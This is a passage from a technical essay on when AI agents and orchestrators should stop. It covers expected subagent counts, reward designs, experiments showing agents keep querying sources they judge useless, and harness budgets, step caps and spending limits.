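Suppose each agent starts m others on average, whatever its position. The first agent starts m, those start m² between them, and so on. The expected total, including the first, is

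1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m)

if m is below 1. With m = 0.5 the total averages two agents, with m = 0.9 it averages ten, and with m = 0.95 it averages 20. A small error in estimating m can therefore double the bill. If m is 1 or more, the sum has no finite value. At exactly 1, a run in which the numbers vary will still end eventually, but the average over many runs has no limit. Above 1, there is some chance that the run never ends.

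This changes how many subagents are worth starting. In the first example, each attempt cost 0.05 and six were worth making. If each subagent starts 0.5 others on average, at the same cost per agent, the average cost of an attempt rises to 0.05/(1 − 0.5), or 0.10. If the 30% chance of success already includes the descendants' help, only four attempts are worth making. An orchestrator that counted only the cost of its direct subagents would still start six.

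A limit on depth makes the expected total number of agents finite, but it can still be very large. Claude Code, by default, allows three layers of subagents below the orchestrator. If each agent above the bottom layer starts three subagents, there are 40 agents in all, and if each starts ten, there are 1,111.

When every agent must deduct a subagent's budget from its own before starting it, all the agents together can never spend more than the first one received. If that was $10 and every agent needs at least $0.25, there can be at most 40 agents, whatever m is and however deep the layers go. Giving each new agent a fresh $10 removes this limit, and the 40 agents in the example above could then spend $400.

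Inherited budgets limit the loss, but the orchestrator still has to divide the money sensibly. If each subtask costs $2 to complete, $8 is enough for four, but eight subagents with $1 each would finish nothing. A subagent may also treat its share as free and use all of it. It should stop and return the rest once the money would achieve more elsewhere, just as a single agent should when dividing a budget between its own steps.

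In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), the orchestrator gives every new subagent a goal, background information, tools and an execution budget. These budgets limit the total across all agents only if the orchestrator also deducts each one from a shared limit.

In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained a model that can start copies of itself, which can start further copies. The trained agents could handle documents too long for one context window, solved harder tasks than those in training, and finished up to 2.5 times as fast when the parts could run in parallel. To limit computation, the researchers capped how many layers deep the copying could go and how many steps each agent could take. In one set of tests the depth limit was 12. If every agent above that depth started two others, there would be 8,191 agents.

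Gandhi and colleagues also needed a reward that didn't encourage delegation for its own sake. Each agent earned a reward of 1 for completing its own task and, in some experiments, a bonus of 0.4 times the share of its direct subagents that succeeded. They used the share because a bonus of 0.4 for every successful subagent would have rewarded the agent for starting more of them, and ten trivial subtasks would have earned 4. Using the share caps the bonus at 0.4, but an agent can still earn all of it by delegating one trivial subtask, and it earns no bonus if it does all the work alone. The researchers left the bonus out when the model already delegated enough. The reward has no penalty for using subagents, so it teaches the agent to delegate well but not to weigh the benefit against the resources used.

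### Can an orchestrator learn when to stop?

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, May 2026) found no explicit method for training an orchestrator to decide when to stop in a selected pool of 84 works. Reinforcement learning trains a model by making choices that led to higher rewards more likely. The pool did include methods for deciding when to start subagents, which ones to give the work to, how to communicate and how to combine results. The systems stopped after a fixed number of steps or when an outside signal indicated that the answer was right.

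The best-documented commercial example in the pool was Agent Swarm, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its orchestrator, Kimi K2.5, could direct up to 100 subagents, and the next version up to 300. According to Zhang, the training reward included one term to keep the orchestrator from doing everything itself and another to discourage it from starting useless subagents. The weights of both terms shrank to zero during training, so by the end the reward depended on the result of the task. These terms correct two faults, but neither deducts from the reward for the resources that one more subagent uses.

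AOrchestra, a system from February 2026, does state such a price. Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AOrchestra*, define the orchestrator's goal as

the chance of success − λ × cost

where λ converts cost into the same units as success. At each step, the orchestrator can only delegate a subtask or finish, so "finish" is an explicit stopping decision. But the researchers didn't train that decision directly on the formula. In one experiment the model learned to imitate recorded examples of good orchestration. In another, a second model repeatedly rewrote the orchestrator's instructions after seeing its results and costs. The new instructions raised accuracy on a test of general assistants by about three percentage points and cut the average cost by 18.5%. Much of that saving could have come from choosing cheaper models for the subagents, which was one of the experiment's main aims.

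Methods that fill the gap have appeared since Zhang's survey. *PFedMA* (October 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an orchestrator that can choose to end the run. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and the reward also takes into account the cost of calling agents. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Liu and Xiong, November 2026) trains an orchestrator to maximise the quality of the result minus a penalty for every call. Before each call, the orchestrator can instead end the run and receive the reward for the work so far. This is the metalevel decision process with subagents as the computations.

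Liu and Xiong also address a problem similar to the main weakness of the one-step rule. Suppose one worker could gather evidence for another to use. Calling the first is a waste unless the second reads its output, and telling the second to read that output achieves nothing on its own. Standard training evaluates each decision while holding the others fixed, so it may reject both changes even though they would help together. Liu and Xiong's method also estimates the effect of changing pairs of decisions together.

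On long versions of five mathematics, reading and programming benchmarks, the orchestrator matched the most accurate of 15 other systems while using fewer tokens. Without the estimates for pairs, accuracy on the two programming benchmarks fell by 7 to 17 percentage points. These results are for the whole policy, so they don't show how good its stopping decisions were. The workers all used a small 7-billion-parameter model. The orchestrator calls them one at a time, so it doesn't learn how many to run in parallel.

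Training of this kind also has to deal with missing comparisons. Zhang points out that when an orchestrator starts a subagent and the task succeeds, nobody sees whether it would have succeeded without the subagent. PORA's training solved the same problem for longer reasoning by finishing each task both with and without it. *E³-Orch* (2026) does something similar for orchestrators by branching a run at a decision and comparing the performance and resource use of the alternatives. But rerunning a subagent that works for an hour takes another hour of computation, far more than generating a few hundred extra tokens of thought.

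## Is it enough to tell a model when to stop?

Training an orchestrator to stop well takes many runs, and most developers can't retrain the model they use. Writing a stopping rule, a budget or a price into the model's instructions is much easier. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works. The researchers gave agents a search tool that could stop returning anything useful, then recorded how the agents judged the results and when they gave up.

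### A search tool that fails on schedule

The agents answered questions that required combining two facts. Each question came with ten encyclopedia paragraphs, two of which contained the facts. An agent had eight actions per question, and could use each to search, look up a keyword or submit an answer. To make the source fail, the researchers replaced a result with a paragraph from another question. The source followed one of six schedules: it never failed, always failed, recovered after one, two or three failures, or worked twice and then failed for good. An agent would therefore do badly on some schedules if it gave up at the first useless result, and on others if it never gave up.

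After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the agent, in the copy, whether that result was useful or useless. They then discarded the copy so the question couldn't affect the run. With three small models, they also asked the agent to estimate its chance of success if it continued and if it answered now.

Success rates alone don't show why an agent stopped. If a source fails from the start, useless results accumulate with each step, so an agent that always answers at step six appears to be reacting to the failures. The researchers therefore compared runs at the same step. In the first group, the agent had judged every result so far useless. In the second, it had judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. The *time-matched contrast* is the share of runs in the first group where the agent answers at that step, minus the same share in the second. It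 is zero for an agent that stops based on the step count or a deadline, and positive for one that stops because it has seen many useless results in a row. It can be negative if agents tend to answer once they have found something useful.

### Agents that recognise a dead source and keep using it

The models called a failing source's results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but they rarely acted on this. After five such judgments in a row, Qwen3-8B answered 1 of 292 questions and the larger Qwen3-32B answered 19 of 284. Five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of these questions, and usually searched until they ran out of actions on the rest. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1 of 284 on its own. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it got 114 right.

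Mistaken beliefs about the value of searching don't fully explain this. Llama-3.1-8B's own estimates favoured answering immediately at 595 decision points, but it answered at only 32 of them. After five useless judgments, the three small models succeeded 15% to 17% of the time when they answered and at most 7% of the time when they continued, which also took about 2.5 more calls.

The other two agents stopped more often. Search-R1, a model trained to search, answered on 18% of questions after judging five results useless, but it also judged most working results useless. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose stopping partly followed the evidence without help, with a contrast of +0.12 based on when the source actually failed. But on the 65 questions where an enforced version of the rule took effect, Sonnet without enforcement ran out of actions on 29.

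### What happened when the agents knew more

The researchers then tried several additions to the instructions:

- *Permission*: the agent may answer from its own knowledge.
- *Budget*: permission, plus a limit of eight actions, a countdown and a warning that unanswered questions count as wrong.
- *Rule in words*: permission, plus an instruction to answer after five useless results in a row.
- *Price*: the budget, plus a charge of 0.05 per search or lookup, with a correct answer worth 1.
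- *Running count*: the harness shows the agent its own judgments and how many in a row were "useless", and asks it to weigh continuing against answering.

In the *enforced rule*, the harness itself acts after five useless judgments in a row. It removes the search tools for the next turn, so the agent can only answer. These are the average success rates over the six schedules, with the time-matched contrast in brackets:

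| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 19.2% (−0.11) | 26.3% (−0.02) | 44.8% (−0.06) | 50.9% (−0.07) |
| Permission | 21.3% (−0.16) | 26.9% (−0.19) | 42.3% (−0.32) | 51.7% (+0.01) |
| Budget | 32.8% (−0.18) | 31.2% (−0.10) | 46.4% (−0.20) | 58.1% (0.00) |
| Rule in words | 20.6% (−0.31) | 26.7% (+0.09) | 43.9% (−0.18) | 52.6% (+0.08) |
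| Price | 32.6% (−0.18) | 31.7% (−0.17) | 45.8% (−0.19) | 57.5% (+0.09) |
| Running count | 36.0% (−0.24) | 26.6% (−0.14) | 42.6% (−0.15) | – |
| Enforced rule | 23.7% (+0.33) | 32.8% (+0.37) | 47.4% (+0.33) | 57.2% (+0.33) |
| Budget and enforced rule | 37.5% (+0.21) | 33.7% (+0.27) | 47.8% (+0.20) | 57.8% (+0.19) |

Only enforcement produced a clearly positive contrast in every model, which is expected because the harness stops the agent on exactly this evidence. The prompts' small effect is more informative. Even when the prompt stated the rule, only Llama and Qwen3-32B followed it, and only partly. Permission made Qwen3-8B stop earlier, but on 55% of the questions where the source recovered after three failures, the model answered before seeing any real results.

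Telling the models their budget worked about as well as the enforced rule for three of them and much better for Qwen2.5-7B, which otherwise tended to answer too early. But the three small models mostly kept going until the budget ran out. On a failing source, they gave 51% to 79% of their answers on the last permitted action. When the researchers doubled the budget, the typical answer moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth, and the agents made about twice as many calls on a failing source without being more successful. Doubling the budget did not change the stopping point under the enforced rule.

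Waiting for the deadline is reasonable if calls are free, because this is then a fixed-budget problem. It is wasteful if the user pays for every call, but the small models still answered at the deadline when told the price.

Claude Haiku 4.5 responded better to a price. On 200 questions, it succeeded 51.8% of the time by itself, 61.1% with the enforced rule and 66.3% with the price in its instructions. Fixes to the software somewhat favoured the price condition. With the price, the model answered almost every question, and its contrast was close to zero. A prompt can therefore improve results greatly without making the agent stop for the right reason, and its effect may change if the budget or the tool changes.

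Anthropic offers a version of the stated budget. According to its *Task budgets*, the model sees a countdown of the tokens left for the whole task and uses it to pace itself. Anthropic calls the budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap" and recommends also enforcing a limit on the length of each response. It warns that if the budget is clearly too small, the model may refuse the task or stop early with a partial result.

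### What the enforced rule gained and lost

With the enforced rule, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate on a source that always failed rose from zero to 38%, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 40% to 51%. Sonnet's average over all six schedules rose by about two points, which could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with the open models on 300 new questions and found the same pattern.

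Asking for a judgment after every result adds three to five model calls per question. If each call used as many resources as a search, the enforced rule would be less efficient than just stating the budget. The harness can avoid most of these calls by looking for phrases in the agent's reasoning that dismiss the latest result. For three of the four open models, this worked about as well as asking for a judgment, but Qwen2.5-7B rarely wrote one down. Counting the words that the question and the result shared also worked about as well as asking.

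An agent that leaves a source can try another instead of giving up. In another test, the agents had a backup search tool that always worked but was described as slower and more expensive. When the main tool was dead, both Qwen3 models usually switched by the fourth action, but Llama did so on only 17% of questions and succeeded on 5%. When the harness disabled the main tool after five useless judgments, Llama's success rate rose to 22%.

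The rule does harm when a source recovers just after the agent has left it. When sources recovered after exactly five failures, enforcing the rule lowered Qwen3-8B's success rate from 41% to 20% and Qwen3-32B's from 43% to 29%. The researchers had chosen the five-failure threshold by trying different thresholds on 100 practice questions, using sources that recovered after at most three failures.

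### Calculating the threshold

We can instead calculate the threshold from the value of computation. Suppose a source is dead with probability 0.2, and a dead source never recovers. A live source gives a useful result half the time. The agent needs only one useful result, which raises the value of the final answer by 0.8. Each call reduces the net value by 0.05.

A dead source always gives a useless result, and a live one does so half the time. After n useless results in a row, the chance that the source is alive is therefore

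P(alive) = (0.8 × 0.5ⁿ) / (0.8 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.2)

and the next call is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × P(alive):

| Useless results in a row | Chance the source is alive | Value of the next call |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.320 |
| 1 | 67% | 0.267 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.200 |
| 3 | 33% | 0.133 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.080 |
| 5 | 11% | 0.044 |

The fifth call is still worth more than 0.05 and the sixth isn't, so the agent should stop after five useless results. Looking one step ahead is enough here because a useful result ends the search and another useless one makes the next call worth even less. So if the agent should stop under the one-step rule now, it should also stop in every state it could still reach. Like Wald's sequential test, the rule adds up evidence until the total crosses a threshold.

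The match with the researchers' threshold of five is a coincidence of the numbers chosen. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption | Stop after |
|---|---|
| As above | 5 useless results |
| A call costs 0.10 | 4 |
| A call costs 0.01 | 8 |
| Half of all sources are dead | 3 |
| One source in 20 is dead | 8 |
| A live source helps 80% of the time | 3 |
| A live source helps 20% of the time | 10 |

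If live sources rarely help, the agent should keep trying for longer, because a useless result is then only weak evidence that the source is dead. A developer could estimate these figures from past runs of each tool and set a separate threshold for each tool.

The most fragile assumption is that dead sources stay dead. Suppose a dead source has a 10% chance of recovering before each new call. The chance that the source is alive then never falls below 20%, however many useless results the agent has seen. The next call is always worth at least 0.08, so the agent should keep trying until it gets something useful. Any chance of recovery above 6.25% per call gives the same result. An agent that searches without end may therefore be following a sensible rule with the wrong estimate of how often sources recover.

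### Telling and enforcing with coding agents

Coding agents also respond weakly to instructions about stopping. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-bench tasks, where it often kept working after its own tests had passed. Its standard instructions ended by asking it to test edge cases. When the researchers replaced that request with an instruction to submit as soon as the relevant tests passed, the cost fell by only 8.4%.

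They also asked the agent, at its first passing test, whether it would submit now. It agreed in 6% to 7% of 439 cases. But in 61% to 72% of the cases where it carried on, its patch already passed the hidden tests.

A simple rule saved more. The harness submitted the patch once the same version had passed the agent's tests twice. On 386 new runs, this cut the cost by 22.8% and lowered the success rate by 1.0 percentage point, although the true loss could be more than two points. Using a fresh run of the same model to judge whether the patch was ready saved less than counting passes.

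The rule's effect depended on the harness and the model. In the SWE-agent harness, it saved 54.2% but lost 2.8 points, because the agent changed its patch more often after passing its tests, and some of those changes were repairs. The rule almost never applied with several other models, since they rarely ran the project's own tests successfully.

Training worked better than instructions. Yang and colleagues trained the model on its own past runs, cut off where the rule would have stopped them. On new tasks, the trained model cost 30% less on its own, and its success rate fell by 1.2 percentage points. When the researchers cut the runs off at random points instead, the model learned to give up and solved only 2.2% of its tasks.

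### What each kind of limit catches

A harness can also enforce limits that don't depend on any judgment about the work:

| Limit | What triggers it | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step cap | A set number of steps | Any loop, eventually | A few very expensive steps |
| Duplicate-call check | The same call repeated, often with the same result | Stuck retries, early | Useless calls that differ slightly |
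| Run budget | The cost of one run, including subagents | Expensive steps and too many subagents | Waste below the limit |
| Monthly spending limit | An organisation's total for the month | The combined cost of many runs | A single bad run, until the total is used up |

Evidence on step caps conflicts. *More with Less* (Gao and Peng, 2026) reports that capping turns at the 75th percentile of an agent's usual run length cut costs by 24% to 68% with minimal effect on the share of tasks solved. Granting extra turns on request saved a further 12% to 24%. When Yang and colleagues applied the same cap to their recorded runs, it saved 13% to 21% but lowered the share of tasks solved by 8 to 16 percentage points. The results differ possibly because the capped agents in *More with Less* were reminded of the limit and could plan for it, while the recorded agents had worked without a limit.

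The loss from a cap also depends on how the harness ends the run. Yang and colleagues found that the success rate fell by at most 4.3 points when the harness submitted the current patch instead of discarding it. Suppose an average run costs $1 and a cap saves 17 cents. If the cap lowers the success rate by 12 points, it is worthwhile only if a fix is worth less than about $1.40. If it lowers the rate by 4 points, the break-even value is about $4.25. For the rule that waits for two passing tests, the break-even value is about $23, based on the 386 new runs.

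A duplicate-call check stops fewer good runs because it looks for a specific fault. One developer's forum post, *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, describes an older Google model that kept adding the same product to a shopping cart, even after the tool returned an error forbidding repeated calls. A check would have ended that run quickly, but it has to ignore irrelevant differences between calls. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, leaves out details such as how long a command took, since these can differ even when nothing has changed. Its documentation recommends the check for smaller models and describes it as rarely necessary for the strongest ones.

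Microsoft's TokenOps enforces a budget for each run during the run. Before every model call, it compares the run's spending with the limit. At about 80% of the budget, it switches to a cheaper model and tells the agent to "answer from what you have". At 100%, it halts the run. It makes these decisions without using a language model. Other policies limit the number of steps, repeated actions and simultaneous calls.

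In an early version, a research agent and a summarising agent shared a $2 budget, but each kept its own count, so together they could spend $4. This mistake is easy to make with subagents. Microsoft fixed it by having both agents record their spending in one shared ledger.

In 27 trials, TokenOps cut the average cost of a run from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents and raised the share of runs that finished within the limit from 67% to 96%. These figures don't measure how many answers were right. Microsoft says that the system can't judge whether the spending was worthwhile, and that the company hasn't built a rule to stop a run when further spending no longer adds value.

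Microsoft also argues that counting steps is a poor substitute for counting dollars, because one step can use thousands of tokens. For coding agents, though, the two are closely related. *TurnCost* (2026) found that the number of turns accounted for 84% of the variation in the logarithm of a run's cost. *CodeClash* (2025) limited agents to 30 turns and $1 per round. The agents almost never reached the dollar limit, but some models often used all their turns. A dollar budget matters more when steps vary greatly in size or the agent can start subagents.

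Limits set by a provider may cover a longer period. Anthropic's *Set a spend limit* describes a monthly cap on spending for Claude's work in an organisation's Slack channels. The cap protects the organisation's budget, but one runaway task could use up much of the month's allowance without reaching it.

Anthropic also offers a cap for a single session, which includes spending by subagents. Avilla (2026), in *Budgets*, demonstrates it with an agent writing a market report on a budget of ten cents. The system checks the cap between model requests, so the run went slightly over and stopped at 12 cents. The agent had made 11 tool calls and written nothing. The session was paused with its files and conversation intact, so when Avilla raised the cap to $5, the agent continued from the same point and finished the report at a total of $1.83. Pausing means that a good run loses little work when it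 is interrupted, although somebody still has to decide whether to resume it.

### Why keep a hard cap

As in the earlier simulation example, a hard cap limits the loss when a stopping rule uses wrong estimates. The agent described earlier thinks a dead source has a 10% chance of recovering before each call. If the source is gone for good, the agent never stops and loses 0.05 on every call. A cap of 20 calls limits the total loss to 1.

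If the agent is right about recovery, the cap takes away very little. Only about 3% of runs would reach 20 calls without a useful result. From there, the agent would need ten more calls on average to gain 0.8. Those calls would subtract 0.5, so the cap loses 0.3 in each of those runs. Averaged over all runs, the loss is about 0.009, less than a fifth of what a single call subtracts. The cap gives this protection only if it covers the whole loop, and Hou and colleagues found dozens of projects in which it didn't.
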